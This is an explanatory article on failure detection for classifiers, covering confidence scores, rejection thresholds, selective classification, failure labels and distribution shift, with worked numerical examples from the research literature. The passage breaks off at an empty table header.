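# Failure detection for classifiers: the formal definition of a confidence score, a rejection threshold and a failure label

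## What is failure detection, and where does its definition come from?

In machine learning, failure detection is the task of identifying a classifier's wrong predictions before anyone knows the right answers. It uses a confidence score, a number that should be higher the more a prediction deserves trust, and a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system outputs the prediction. Otherwise it withholds the prediction, often so that a person can look at the case. Designers of character-reading machines worked with this idea in the 1950s. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) stated it in a general form for image classifiers, taken mostly from earlier work on classifiers that may decline to answer.

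### Classifiers and their probabilities

A classifier is a model that gives each input a probability for every class in a fixed list. Suppose the inputs are photographs and the classes are cat, dog and fox. For a given photograph a neural network first computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit: say 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

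pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probability vector (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The predicted label is the argmax, the class with the highest probability. In this case the argmax is "cat" and the maximum probability is 0.67.

That 0.67 is the maximum softmax response, the simplest confidence score, but it can mislead if taken at face value as a measure of how sure the classifier is. The exponential function grows fast, so a modest change in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. Raising the cat logit from 2 to 4, for example, raises the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, traced many overconfident errors to this property. When they fed random noise to a classifier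 of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The average was 86% on real digits that it misclassified.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the predicted label ŷ agrees with the true label y:

Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 𝕀(yᵢ = ŷᵢ)

The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and for 0 when it is false. If the classifier labels seven photographs out of ten correctly, its accuracy is 0.7.

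Those ten photographs have to be new to the classifier. A model can fit the peculiarities of its training examples, and its error rate on them is then too low, so researchers keep a held-out test set of labelled examples that they leave out of training. Statisticians knew about this problem well before neural networks became common. In a 1968 paper reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Peter Lachenbruch and Ray Mickey drew 288 simulated samples, built a simple two-class rule from each, and compared several estimates of the rule's error rate with the true rate. The estimate made from the same data as the rule was off by more than 20 percentage points in 88 of the samples, and they found it far too optimistic unless the sample was large. Failure detection needs the same precaution, because a classifier makes few mistakes on its training examples, so they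 are a poor test of whether a confidence score can detect mistakes.

### Prevention, detection and the silent failure

The classifier in the example got three photographs out of ten wrong. Its developers could train a better one, with more data or a larger network, and perhaps reduce the mistakes to two. They could also leave the classifier alone and try to catch its mistakes as they occur. Jaeger and colleagues call improving the classifier "failure prevention" and catching the mistakes that remain "failure detection". Researchers measure prevention mainly by accuracy, including accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data, which they call robustness.

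*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes errors that more training data of the same kind will not prevent. Sometimes the input does not determine the class. For example, a photograph taken at dusk may fit a cat and a fox equally well. Sometimes the chosen family of models is too simple, as when a model that can only draw straight boundaries has to separate classes along a curve. The paper calls withholding predictions in such regions ambiguity rejection. It also describes novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data, which may come from a broken sensor or from a change in the world since training. An ordinary classifier cannot decline to predict in any of these cases. Given a photograph of a meerkat, the example classifier still spreads a total probability of 1 over cat, dog and fox, and predicts the most probable of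 the three.

A silent failure is a wrong prediction that the system accepts. It is the event to avoid because it looks the same to the user as a correct answer, so nothing prompts a check. When the system withholds a prediction, whether wrong or correct, someone has to spend time on the case but still has a chance to get the answer right. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical model that classifies a difficult case with high confidence when it should flag the case for a doctor. How much worse a silent failure is depends on the setting, because needless withholding can also be a serious problem where human review is slow or scarce.

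Prevention and detection both reduce silent failures, so more of one can make up for less of the other. In the example, a confidence score that catches two of the three mistakes leaves one silent failure, and so does a better classifier that makes only one mistake but has no failure detection. The two tasks also affect each other, because some confidence scores require training the classifier differently, which can add or remove mistakes. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues reject judging a confidence score without considering the classifier it comes from.

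### From the reject option to selective classification

C. K. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), another of the papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, deals with machines that read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Bad printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous. For an alphabet of c characters, Chow gave the machine c + 1 possible decisions, one for each character and one to reject. He weighted each outcome by how bad it was, with the lowest weight for a correct reading, a higher one for a rejection and the highest for a misreading. The weight of a misreading was usually much larger than that of a rejection, because undetected errors, now called silent failures, were the most serious concern in the machine's design.

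One simple circuit in the paper already has all the parts of the later definition. It produces one output per character and picks the character with the highest output, but rejects the input if the second-highest output exceeds a preset fraction of the highest. The ratio of the highest output to the second-highest works as a confidence score, and the preset fraction sets the threshold. Chow did not consider this circuit optimal in general, and derived the rule with the lowest expected cost, assuming that the designer knows the statistics of the characters and the noise.

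Chow's second paper on the subject, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes an optimal rejection rule and relates the probability of error to the probability of rejection. Later writers often treat it as the starting point. For instance, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit it with the model in which rejection has an explicit cost, although Chow's 1957 paper had already assigned a weight to rejection.

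Designers rarely know the statistics that Chow took as given. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied what a learner can guarantee from a finite set of training examples. They called classification with a reject option "selective classification" and defined a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). The first, f, is an ordinary classifier. The second, g, is the selection function, which gives each input a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the system accepts the prediction. If g takes only the values 0 and 1, the decision to accept is deterministic. They evaluated the pair by its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and its risk, the average loss on those inputs. Both measures are necessary because a system can reach zero risk by rejecting everything.

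El-Yaniv and Wiener's main results concern noise-free problems, in which at least one of the rules available to the learner is perfect. They proposed rejecting every input on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. The perfect rule is always among those that fit, so any prediction on which they all agree must be correct. No other method that guarantees zero errors can have larger coverage, and when the number of possible rules is finite, the share of rejected inputs shrinks as training data accumulate. When the number is infinite, there may be no guarantee on coverage. Even for classifiers that separate two classes by a straight boundary, there are distributions of inputs on which a learner must reject everything to guarantee zero errors. Their selection function does not use the classifier's own probabilities, and they contrasted it with the common heuristic of setting a threshold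 on a classifier's soft outputs.

### The neural-network baseline and the four fields

That heuristic became the reference point for neural networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax response to predict whether a trained classifier would make an error on a held-out example, and whether an example came from a different distribution than the training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, wrong predictions had an average probability of 80%, so the number taken literally gives little warning of an error. Yet a randomly chosen correct prediction scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time, so the ranking of the scores was still informative. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well the scores separated correct predictions from wrong ones across all thresholds, without recommending a particular threshold or assigning a cost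 to rejection.

The paper was very influential. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its baseline as still hard to beat five years later. Much of the later deep-learning work on uncertainty also had no explicit rejection rule. Franc and colleagues observed that researchers in this area look for an uncertainty score (the reverse of a confidence score) that predicts errors but do not formulate the problem as rejection, even though most of these papers use measures from research on rejection to evaluate their scores.

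Jaeger and colleagues counted four fields whose papers open with nearly the same statement of purpose, namely that classifiers may fail silently and that users need a warning:

- Misclassification detection tests how well a score separates a classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, almost always on test images of the same kind as the training images.
- Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a score can tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In practice the unfamiliar inputs are images of classes that are missing from the classifier's list.
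- Selective classification continues the line of Chow and of El-Yaniv and Wiener, and studies the trade-off between coverage and the error rate among accepted predictions.
- Predictive uncertainty quantification seeks confidence values that are meaningful in general. Its usual tests reward a classifier both for ranking its predictions well and for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the observed share of correct answers.

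The purposes of these fields overlap more than their tests do. When a method for out-of-distribution detection is tested on the animal classifier, its score rises if it flags the meerkat but falls if it flags a dog that the classifier took for a cat, because a dog is a familiar kind of input. The separation also kept similar methods from being compared. Jaeger and colleagues point to three methods for learning a confidence score, one each from misclassification detection, selective classification and out-of-distribution detection, that were closely similar in concept and technique but had never been compared.

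To bring the fields together, they defined failure detection for a pair (m, g), where m is the classifier and g is the confidence score. The system outputs a prediction only when g(x) is at least the threshold τ. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's pair, g was the probability of accepting an input. Here it can be any real number, and it doesn't determine whether an input is accepted until τ is set. This looser requirement lets the definition cover many methods. The score can be a softmax probability, a measure of how close an input lies to the training data, or the output of a second network trained to predict the classifier's errors.

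Jaeger and colleagues credit the definition to selective classification, which they say was the only one of the four fields to have already stated the task in this generic form. They trace the idea of a classifier that may abstain to Chow in 1957 and to El-Yaniv and Wiener. They argue that the other three fields should adopt the definition whenever their stated purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes. Their emphasis differs from that of work on selective classification, which tries to prevent and detect failures together and may compare different classifiers under the same confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues keep the classifier's architecture and training fixed as far as the methods allow, so that differences in the result come from the confidence score and any effect that score has on the classifier.

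## How does a threshold turn a classifier into one that predicts or filters?

The pair (m, g) of Jaeger and colleagues becomes a working system once someone fixes the threshold τ. Equation 1 of their paper gives the system's output for an input x:

(m, g)(x) = P(y | x, w), if g(x) ≥ τ

(m, g)(x) = filter, otherwise

As before, m is the classifier and g(x) is the confidence score of the input x. The threshold τ is the same for every input. The classifier's parameters, w, are the numbers it learned in training, and P(y | x, w) is its probability vector for x, such as (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) for cat, dog and fox. The system outputs the marker "filter" when it does not output a prediction.

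Suppose ten photographs have the confidence scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. At a threshold of τ = 0.75, the system accepts the six highest-scoring predictions and filters out the other four, so its coverage is 0.6. The rule depends only on the scores and the threshold, not on which predictions are wrong, so the system can apply it to new photographs whose true labels are unknown.

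### Variants of the definition

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines the output as the predicted label m(x), whereas Jaeger and colleagues use the probability vector. Both versions accept the same inputs. The vector carries more information, since a user who receives (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) can see that "dog" was the runner-up and can recover the label by taking the argmax. The label version also covers classifiers that produce no probabilities.

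Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, keep the probability vector but write the score as g(f, x), where f is the classifier. This shows that a photograph's score may depend on the classifier as well as on the photograph. The notation g(x) leaves this dependence implicit, which is fine as long as the classifier stays the same.

The rule also has an equivalent form with a selection function s, which has only the values 0 and 1:

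s(x) = 1 if g(x) ≥ τ, and s(x) = 0 otherwise

The system outputs its prediction when s(x) = 1 and filters the input when s(x) = 0. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier this way and builds the selection function from a score and a threshold. The paper uses g for the selection function and κ for the confidence score, which can cause confusion. With this definition, coverage is the average of s(x) over all inputs, which is 6/10 in the example.

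Conversely, any fixed rule for accepting or filtering inputs fits Equation 1 if g(x) is 1 for the inputs to accept and 0 for the rest, with τ = 1. With this binary score, the user can only apply the original rule, accept everything or accept nothing. A graded score gives a different selection function for each threshold, and the user can switch between them without retraining.

| Source | Output if accepted | Output otherwise | Condition for accepting |
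|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | probability vector | "filter" | g(x) ≥ τ |
| Traub and colleagues | label | "reject" | g(x) ≥ τ |
| Nguyen and colleagues | probability vector | "detect" | g(f, x) ≥ τ |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | label | "don't know" | κ(x) ≥ θ |
| Hendrickx and colleagues | prediction | ∅ | c(x, h) > τ |
| Franc and colleagues | label | "reject" | s(x) ≤ θ |

In the last row s is an uncertainty score, so the inequality points the other way. That row gives the version without randomization.

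### Raising the threshold

Raising τ can remove inputs from the accepted set but never add any. If τ′ is larger than τ, every input with g(x) ≥ τ′ also has g(x) ≥ τ, so the inputs accepted at τ′ are a subset of those accepted at τ. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.92 filters the photographs with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, in addition to the four already filtered, and leaves three accepted.

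Raising τ therefore cannot increase the coverage or the number of silent failures, but it can increase the error rate among accepted predictions. For example, if one of six accepted predictions is wrong and a higher threshold rejects one of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 1/6 to 1/5. Whether a higher threshold lowers the error rate depends on how well the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

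On a fixed set of inputs, many thresholds accept the same items. Every τ above 0.70 and up to 0.80, for example, accepts the same six photographs. Because the ten photographs have different scores, there are exactly eleven possible accepted sets, containing from zero to ten photographs. At a threshold of 0.40 or less, the system behaves like the ordinary classifier, and at any threshold above 0.99 it filters out everything. Thresholds that accept the same photographs from these ten may still give different results on a new one. A new photograph with a score of 0.75 is accepted at τ = 0.71 but filtered out at τ = 0.79.

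### Rescaling the score

Applying a strictly increasing function h to both the score g(x) and the threshold τ leaves the decision on every input unchanged. Strictly increasing means that a larger input always gives a larger output, so h(g(x)) ≥ h(τ) exactly when g(x) ≥ τ. Scores with different numerical values can therefore lead to the same decisions.

Squaring, for example, is strictly increasing for positive numbers. The scores 0.80 and 0.70, which lie on either side of the threshold, become 0.64 and 0.49, and the threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.5625. The system still accepts six photographs. The threshold has to change along with the scores, because the system would accept only four photographs if it compared the squared scores with 0.75.

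This property explains why such different quantities can serve as confidence scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that some researchers object to reading softmax outputs as probabilities, and reply that a score used for rejection only has to rank the inputs coherently. Their definition requires positive scores and thresholds, but one score they test is minus a variance, which is never positive. Applying an increasing function such as the exponential makes these scores positive without changing their ranking.

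Applying a decreasing function to the score reverses the inequality. If u(x) = 1 − g(x) is an uncertainty score, "accept if g(x) ≥ 0.75" becomes "accept if u(x) ≤ 0.25". Franc and colleagues, who use uncertainty scores throughout, show that a score supports the best possible rejection rule if it ranks inputs in the same order as the classifier's probability of error on each input, even if the two aren't equal. The threshold must change to match the score.

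The guarantee covers only functions of the final score. Changing the logits before the softmax can reorder the inputs, because the maximum probability depends on all the logits together. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). Maximum softmax response ranks the first slightly higher, and a threshold of 0.49 accepts it and filters the second. Doubling all the logits squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the maximum values become 0.51 and 0.63. The order flips, and no threshold on the new score can accept the first photograph and filter the second. Traub and colleagues include scores from rescaled logits as separate entries in their comparison of confidence scores.

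Thresholds that vary between classes change the order of predictions too. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems with several local thresholds, which help when the score is more accurate for some classes than for others or when mistakes on some classes are more serious. Suppose a prediction of "cat" needs a score of 0.75 and a prediction of "fox" needs 0.90. A "cat" prediction with a score of 0.80 then passes, while a "fox" prediction with 0.85 does not. Equation 1 has only one τ, but it can express this rule if we subtract the predicted class's threshold from each score and set τ to 0. The "cat" prediction then has a score of 0.05 and the "fox" prediction has −0.05.

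### Tied scores

Any threshold accepts both of two inputs with equal scores or rejects both, which limits the coverages that a system can reach. Suppose we replace the scores of the ten photographs with coarse grades, giving 3 for an original score of at least 0.90, 2 for a score from 0.60 up to 0.90, and 1 for anything lower. Four photographs have grade 3, four have grade 2 and two have grade 1. The possible coverages are now 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, so no threshold reproduces the coverage of 0.6 that the original scores gave at τ = 0.75. The guarantee for rescaled scores does not apply because grading merges different scores, which makes it an increasing function but not a strictly increasing one.

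Some published scores can take only a few values. The simplest score of Nguyen and colleagues uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. They describe each class by K visual attributes, such as "humps on back" for a camel. For a given image, they rank the attributes of all classes by fit and keep the best K. The predicted class is the one with the most attributes among these K, and the score is its number of attributes there divided by K. They use K = 10 for CIFAR-10, which allows at most ten different scores. Among any 10,000 images, at least 1,000 must therefore share the same score, and no threshold can separate them. Their second version gives more weight to attributes near the top of the ranking, so it has many more possible values.

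Ties also occur with scores that could take any value. Jaeger and colleagues report that methods often give several inputs a score of exactly 0 or 1, in some cases because the computer rounds nearly equal numbers to the same value. They found that existing evaluation software treated each tied input as a separate decision, although no threshold could separate them. The results therefore depended on the arbitrary order of the tied inputs, which added considerable noise. Their corrected version moves each tied group across the threshold in one step.

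Randomization makes the missing coverages reachable. In the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues, restated here for a confidence score, the system accepts every input with g(x) > τ, filters every input with g(x) < τ, and accepts an input with g(x) = τ with some probability q. For a target coverage ω the probability is

q = (ω − share of inputs above τ) / (share of inputs exactly at τ)

With the coarse grades, a target of 0.6 and a threshold of 2, this gives q = (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.5. The system accepts all four photographs of grade 3 and decides each of the four photographs of grade 2 by a coin toss. On average it accepts two of those, for a total of six. The target holds only on average, because the probability of accepting exactly two of the four is 37.5%.

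Franc and colleagues introduce the coin toss for a user who wants the lowest error rate compatible with a minimum coverage. Without randomization, a user who needs a coverage of 0.6 has to accept all of grade 2 and reaches 0.8, accepting more of the less reliable predictions than necessary. With randomization, two photographs with the same score may be treated differently purely by chance, which could be hard to defend in a hospital. If the scores vary continuously, the probability that an input falls exactly on the threshold is zero, so randomization is unnecessary.

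A system can also break ties by a fixed rule, which amounts to replacing the score with a finer one. When Franc and colleagues compute results on a finite sample, they break ties by each input's position in the list. This makes every coverage reachable, but an input's position contains no information about whether its prediction is correct. An informative tie-breaker, perhaps the gap between the two highest class probabilities, would be more useful.

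The choice between ≥ and > matters only when a score equals the threshold τ. Jaeger and colleagues accept such a score, whereas Hendrickx and colleagues reject it. Traub and colleagues use ≥ in their equation but write "larger than" τ in their text. At τ = 0.75, both rules give the same result for all ten photographs. At τ = 0.80, the rule with ≥ accepts six photographs and the rule with > accepts five. With the coarse grades and τ = 2, the rule with ≥ accepts eight and the rule with > accepts four.

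On a fixed set of inputs, a small change in τ makes either convention give the same decisions as the other, so it doesn't matter which one is used. Mixing the two can still cause errors, because thresholds often equal observed scores. For instance, Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm uses the score of one of the labelled examples as its threshold. Implementing the rule with > would then filter that example and all others with the same score.

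### Where the score comes from

Equation 1 does not specify how g computes its value. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term "rejector" for the part of a system that decides whether to withhold a prediction. They distinguish three architectures by how information flows between the rejector and the classifier at prediction time.

A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output or its internal properties. It can use the maximum softmax response, for example, or Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network many times on one input, each time with randomly chosen units switched off. Geifman and El-Yaniv measure uncertainty by the variance of the output for the most probable class across these runs. Another example is ConfidNet, an additional network trained after the classifier to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Dependent rejectors can be added to an existing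 classifier, and they can detect ambiguous inputs because they have access to the classifier's uncertainty between classes. Their performance depends heavily on how informative the chosen score is.

A separated rejector uses no information from the classifier. It typically examines each input first and passes on only those it accepts. One common design encloses the training data in a sphere and rejects inputs outside it. Such a rejector works with any classifier, and it saves computation because the classifier never processes the rejected inputs. Without the classifier's output, it is mainly useful for novelty rejection, as with the meerkat, and has more difficulty with a blurred cat that the classifier is likely to mistake for a fox. Setting the threshold can also be a problem. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that some outlier detectors never give a new input a more extreme score than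 the most extreme training example, so any threshold either rejects no inputs or also rejects some of the training data.

An integrated rejector forms a single model with the classifier, and the two are trained together. SelectiveNet (2019), for example, is a neural network in which one shared body feeds both a layer that predicts the class and a layer that decides whether to reject the input. An older design for two classes draws two boundaries instead of one and rejects inputs that fall between them. Training both parts together can improve both, because the classifier does not have to fit examples that the system will reject anyway. But this approach requires detailed knowledge of the classifier and often a new learning algorithm. Changing the share of rejected inputs may also require retraining the whole model, as it does when the model outputs only a class or a rejection, with no graded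 score to which a new threshold could be applied.

Similar rejectors can have different architectures. A rejector that measures how far a photograph lies from the training data is separated if it compares raw pixels, and dependent if it compares the classifier's internal representations of the images. Joint training alone does not make a rejector integrated. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a system of two neural networks that are trained together but operate independently afterwards, and they classify its rejector as separated.

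Equation 1 covers all of these cases, but it can make m and g look more independent than they are. With a separated rejector, or a score computed from a finished classifier, one can replace g without changing any prediction. Joint training usually prevents this, and Monte Carlo dropout can too. If the system averages the class probabilities over its repeated runs, as in one of the methods Jaeger and colleagues tested, the average may favour a different class than a single run would.

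### What happens to a filtered input

The definition does not specify what should happen after the classifier filters an input. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that monitors floods and wildfires and calls for human intervention when its confidence is low, and Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a self-driving car that alerts its driver to take over. An expert may be able to examine a filtered photograph the next day, but a driver has to react within seconds, and Equation 1 does not represent this difference.

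In the ten-photograph example, the same classifier, score and threshold allow several ways of handling the four filtered photographs. A person could label them from scratch or first see the withheld probability vector as a suggestion. The system could request a sharper photograph and try again, or it could discard the four cases. The definition assigns no penalty to any of these options and sets no limit on how many cases a reviewer can handle. It also doesn't specify how often the reviewer is right, so a user cannot work out from it how many of the ten photographs will end up with a correct label.

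## What counts as a failure?

Accepting or filtering a prediction takes only a score and a threshold, but judging that decision afterwards takes a record of which predictions were wrong. Jaeger and colleagues keep this record with a binary failure label. Equation 2 of their paper gives the definition:

y_f(x, w, y) = 𝕀(y ≠ ŷ(x, w))

The failure label is 1 if the true label y differs from the predicted label ŷ, the argmax, and 0 if they agree.

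Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) for cat, dog and fox. The argmax is "cat", so the prediction is a success, although the wrong classes have a total probability of 0.50. If the classifier gives a photograph of a dog the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), it predicts "cat" again, and this prediction is a failure. Neither the size of the top probability nor the threshold affects these labels. With maximum softmax response as the score, a threshold of 0.60 would filter the correct prediction and accept the wrong one, but their failure labels would still be 0 and 1.

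The label also doesn't depend on how close the classifier came to the right class, or on why it chose the class it did. If the animal is a dog, the vectors (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) both give a failure. Jaeger and colleagues found two photographs of raccoons that their network classified correctly but with low confidence, even though the animals' faces were visible. They suspect that the network relied on something other than the faces, perhaps the background, but both predictions are successes under Equation 2.

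In the running example of ten photographs, the three failures have scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.75 sorts the photographs as follows:

| | Correct (failure label 0) | Wrong (failure label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Filtered | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.40 |

Changing the threshold would move photographs between rows but not between columns. There is one silent failure, in the top right cell, where the failure label is 1 and the score is at least τ. The average of the ten failure labels is 0.3, which is the classifier's error rate.

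Papers differ in which class they call "positive". Jaeger and colleagues usually treat correct predictions as the positive class, so a silent failure is a false positive in their equations. Other researchers treat failures as the positive class, which makes a silent failure a false negative.

### The label depends on the classifier

Equation 2 includes the parameters w because the failure label depends on the classifier's prediction. The true label of a dog photograph is the same for every classifier, but one classifier may predict it correctly and another may not, even if the two have the same accuracy. Researchers can therefore publish true labels with a test set, but they have to compute failure labels separately for each classifier.

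This causes a problem when a confidence score needs its own training procedure. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and three scores whose values happen to match on every image. Training with one score makes the classifier less accurate. Training with another changes which images it gets wrong but not how many, and the third score leaves its predictions unchanged. Because the failure labels differ, a test of how well each score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones gives very different results, even though the scores' values are identical. The score that made the classifier less accurate gets the best result.

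The ten photographs show how this can happen. With failures at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, there are 21 ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one, and the correct prediction has the higher score in 14 of them, or 67%. Suppose a new training procedure leaves all the scores unchanged but makes the classifier fail on the photographs at 0.60 and 0.50 as well. The correct prediction then has the higher score in 22 of 25 pairs, or 88%. The ranking looks much better because the additional mistakes are easy to detect, yet a user who sets the threshold at 0.55 gets three silent failures instead of two.

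Something similar happened with ConfidNet, an additional network that learns to predict the probability of the true class. Its original publication reported better results than a baseline that takes the maximum softmax response after averaging over Monte Carlo dropout runs. Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. ConfidNet scored a correct prediction higher than a wrong one in 88.9% of random pairs, compared with 87.5% for the baseline. But the classifier's accuracy was 73.3% with ConfidNet and 75.5% with the baseline, so ConfidNet had about 200 more failures on 9,000 test images. Among twelve scores, ConfidNet came first for ranking alone but sixth on a measure that also counts the classifier's mistakes, where the dropout baseline came second.

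Methods like ConfidNet also use the classifier's failures as training examples. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) points out that such methods may fail when the classifier is very accurate on its training data, because there are few or no mistakes to learn from.

### Failures and outliers

Research on out-of-distribution detection replaces the failure label with an outlier label, which is 1 if an input comes from outside the training distribution and 0 otherwise. This label does not depend on the classifier's predictions.

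Jaeger and colleagues compare the two labels on the ape-and-bear classifier. Their example includes apes of breeds missing from the training data, a meerkat, and a photograph of a house number. The table applies both labels to cases like these.

| Photograph | Prediction | Outlier label | Failure label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear of a familiar breed | bear | 0 | 0 |
| Bear of a familiar breed | ape | 0 | 1 |
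| Ape of an unseen breed | ape | unclear | 0 |
| Ape of an unseen breed | bear | unclear | 1 |
| Meerkat | ape or bear | 1 | 1 |
| House number | ape or bear | 1 | 1 |

The outlier label and the failure label agree on the meerkat and the house number. They disagree on the familiar bear that the classifier took for an ape, because the bear is not an outlier but the prediction is wrong. For the unseen breed, the outlier label depends on how much variation one counts as normal, and researchers can reasonably differ about that. The failure label doesn't depend on that choice, because the animal is still an ape and the prediction is either right or wrong.

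Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and no class labels, for example when the task is to find unusual items in an unlabelled collection. They object to it only when the stated purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes.

### Where failures come from

Some failures occur on inputs of the same kind as the training data, such as the photograph taken at dusk. Jaeger and colleagues call these failures inlier misclassifications.

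Other failures follow a distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. A covariate shift preserves the labels, so every input still belongs to one of the classifier's classes. The image may be blurred or noisy, come from a different hospital scanner, or show an unfamiliar breed of a familiar animal. Jaeger and colleagues group the last two cases as "sub-class shift" and treat corrupted images separately. They use "subpopulation shift" for unseen variants of a class, but other authors use it for a change in how often the known classes occur.

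A covariate shift usually produces more failures, though by very different amounts. These are the accuracies of the convolutional networks that Jaeger and colleagues used to test maximum softmax response:

| Data | Type of shift | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted images | 94.3% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted images | 75.1% | 47.4% |
| BREEDS (everyday objects and animals) | unseen variants of each class | 92.7% | 63.6% |
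| CAMELYON-17 (tissue under a microscope) | another hospital | 94.0% | 73.9% |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | other camera sites | 76.2% | 73.2% |

Almost three quarters of the predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were correct. If corrupted images count as outliers, a detector that rejected all of them would be perfect by the outlier label, but it would discard far more correct predictions than wrong ones. On iWildCam, a different kind of network, a vision transformer, was slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs (74.0%) than on the familiar ones (72.8%). An unfamiliar input is therefore only weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, as long as the true class is one of the classes the classifier can predict.

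### New classes

In a new-class shift, the true class is missing from the classifier's list of classes. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish semantic shifts, which change the object but keep the context (the meerkat), from non-semantic shifts, which change the context too (the house number). The literature on out-of-distribution detection often calls these shifts "near" and "far". Jaeger and colleagues find "near" misleading, because a blurred photograph of a bear is nearer to the training data than a meerkat is.

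Equation 2 assumes that the true label is one of the classifier's classes, but it can be extended to new classes. If the classes are "ape" and "bear" and the true label is "meerkat", the failure label is 1 whatever the classifier predicts. Every prediction on a new class is a failure by definition, even if the classifier improves, unless someone adds that class to its list.

A test of new-class detection also needs images from familiar classes, and the classifier gets some of those wrong. Suppose we add ten photographs of meerkats to the ten in the running example. Under the outlier label, the original ten are inliers and the meerkats are outliers, so a confidence score does worse if it ranks the three misclassified inliers among the meerkats. Under the failure label, there are seven successes and thirteen failures, so the test measures the detection of ordinary mistakes as well as meerkats.

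Jaeger and colleagues propose dropping the misclassified inliers from this test. The score then only has to separate the seven successes from the ten meerkats. A more accurate classifier still benefits, because fewer of its inliers are dropped. With three mistakes, 7 of the 17 remaining predictions (41%) are correct, and with two mistakes this would rise to 8 of 18 (44%).

Removing misclassified inliers from the test set can change how confidence scores rank. On iWildCam, with a vision transformer as the classifier, the highest logit averaged over dropout runs ranked first of nine scores when these inliers were included, and eighth when Jaeger and colleagues removed them. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, went from seventh to first. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the order hardly changed. The likely reason for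 the difference is that classifiers misclassify many familiar images on iWildCam and few on SVHN.

One drawback of the proposal is that accuracy depends heavily on how many outliers the researcher adds. The CIFAR-10 network with 94.3% accuracy gets about 8,490 of its 9,000 test images right. Adding 10,000 images from CIFAR-100 as the new classes lowers accuracy on the combined test to 45.9%, while adding 26,032 images of house numbers instead lowers it to 24.6%. Neither mixture reflects how often a real system would meet an unknown class, so the results are useful for comparing confidence scores on the same mixture but not for predicting a failure rate in use.

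### A narrower definition

Zhu and colleagues use "failure prediction" only for detecting mistakes on inputs from the training distribution. This includes the misclassified bear but not the meerkat, which falls under out-of-distribution detection, a task they define separately. They argue that most inputs to a deployed system come from known classes and that mistakes on them are common, yet detecting these mistakes has received far less attention than detecting unknown classes.

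They also have a theoretical reason for separating the tasks, which is that the best rules for them differ. To reject mistakes on known classes, the system should accept an input x if

max P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c

where the maximum is over the known classes, and c is the cost of rejecting an input if accepting a wrong prediction costs 1. To reject new classes, it should accept x if

p(x | in) / p(x | out) > (1 − π) / π

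where p(x | in) and p(x | out) are the densities of known-class and new-class inputs at x, and π is the share of inputs that come from known classes. The first rule asks whether the known classes are easy to tell apart at x. The second asks whether x looks like an input from the known classes at all.

An example shows how the rules can conflict. Suppose each input is a single number. Two equally common classes make up 90% of inputs and follow normal distributions with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% come from new classes and are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10.

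| Input x | Highest probability among the known classes | Probability that x comes from a known class | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
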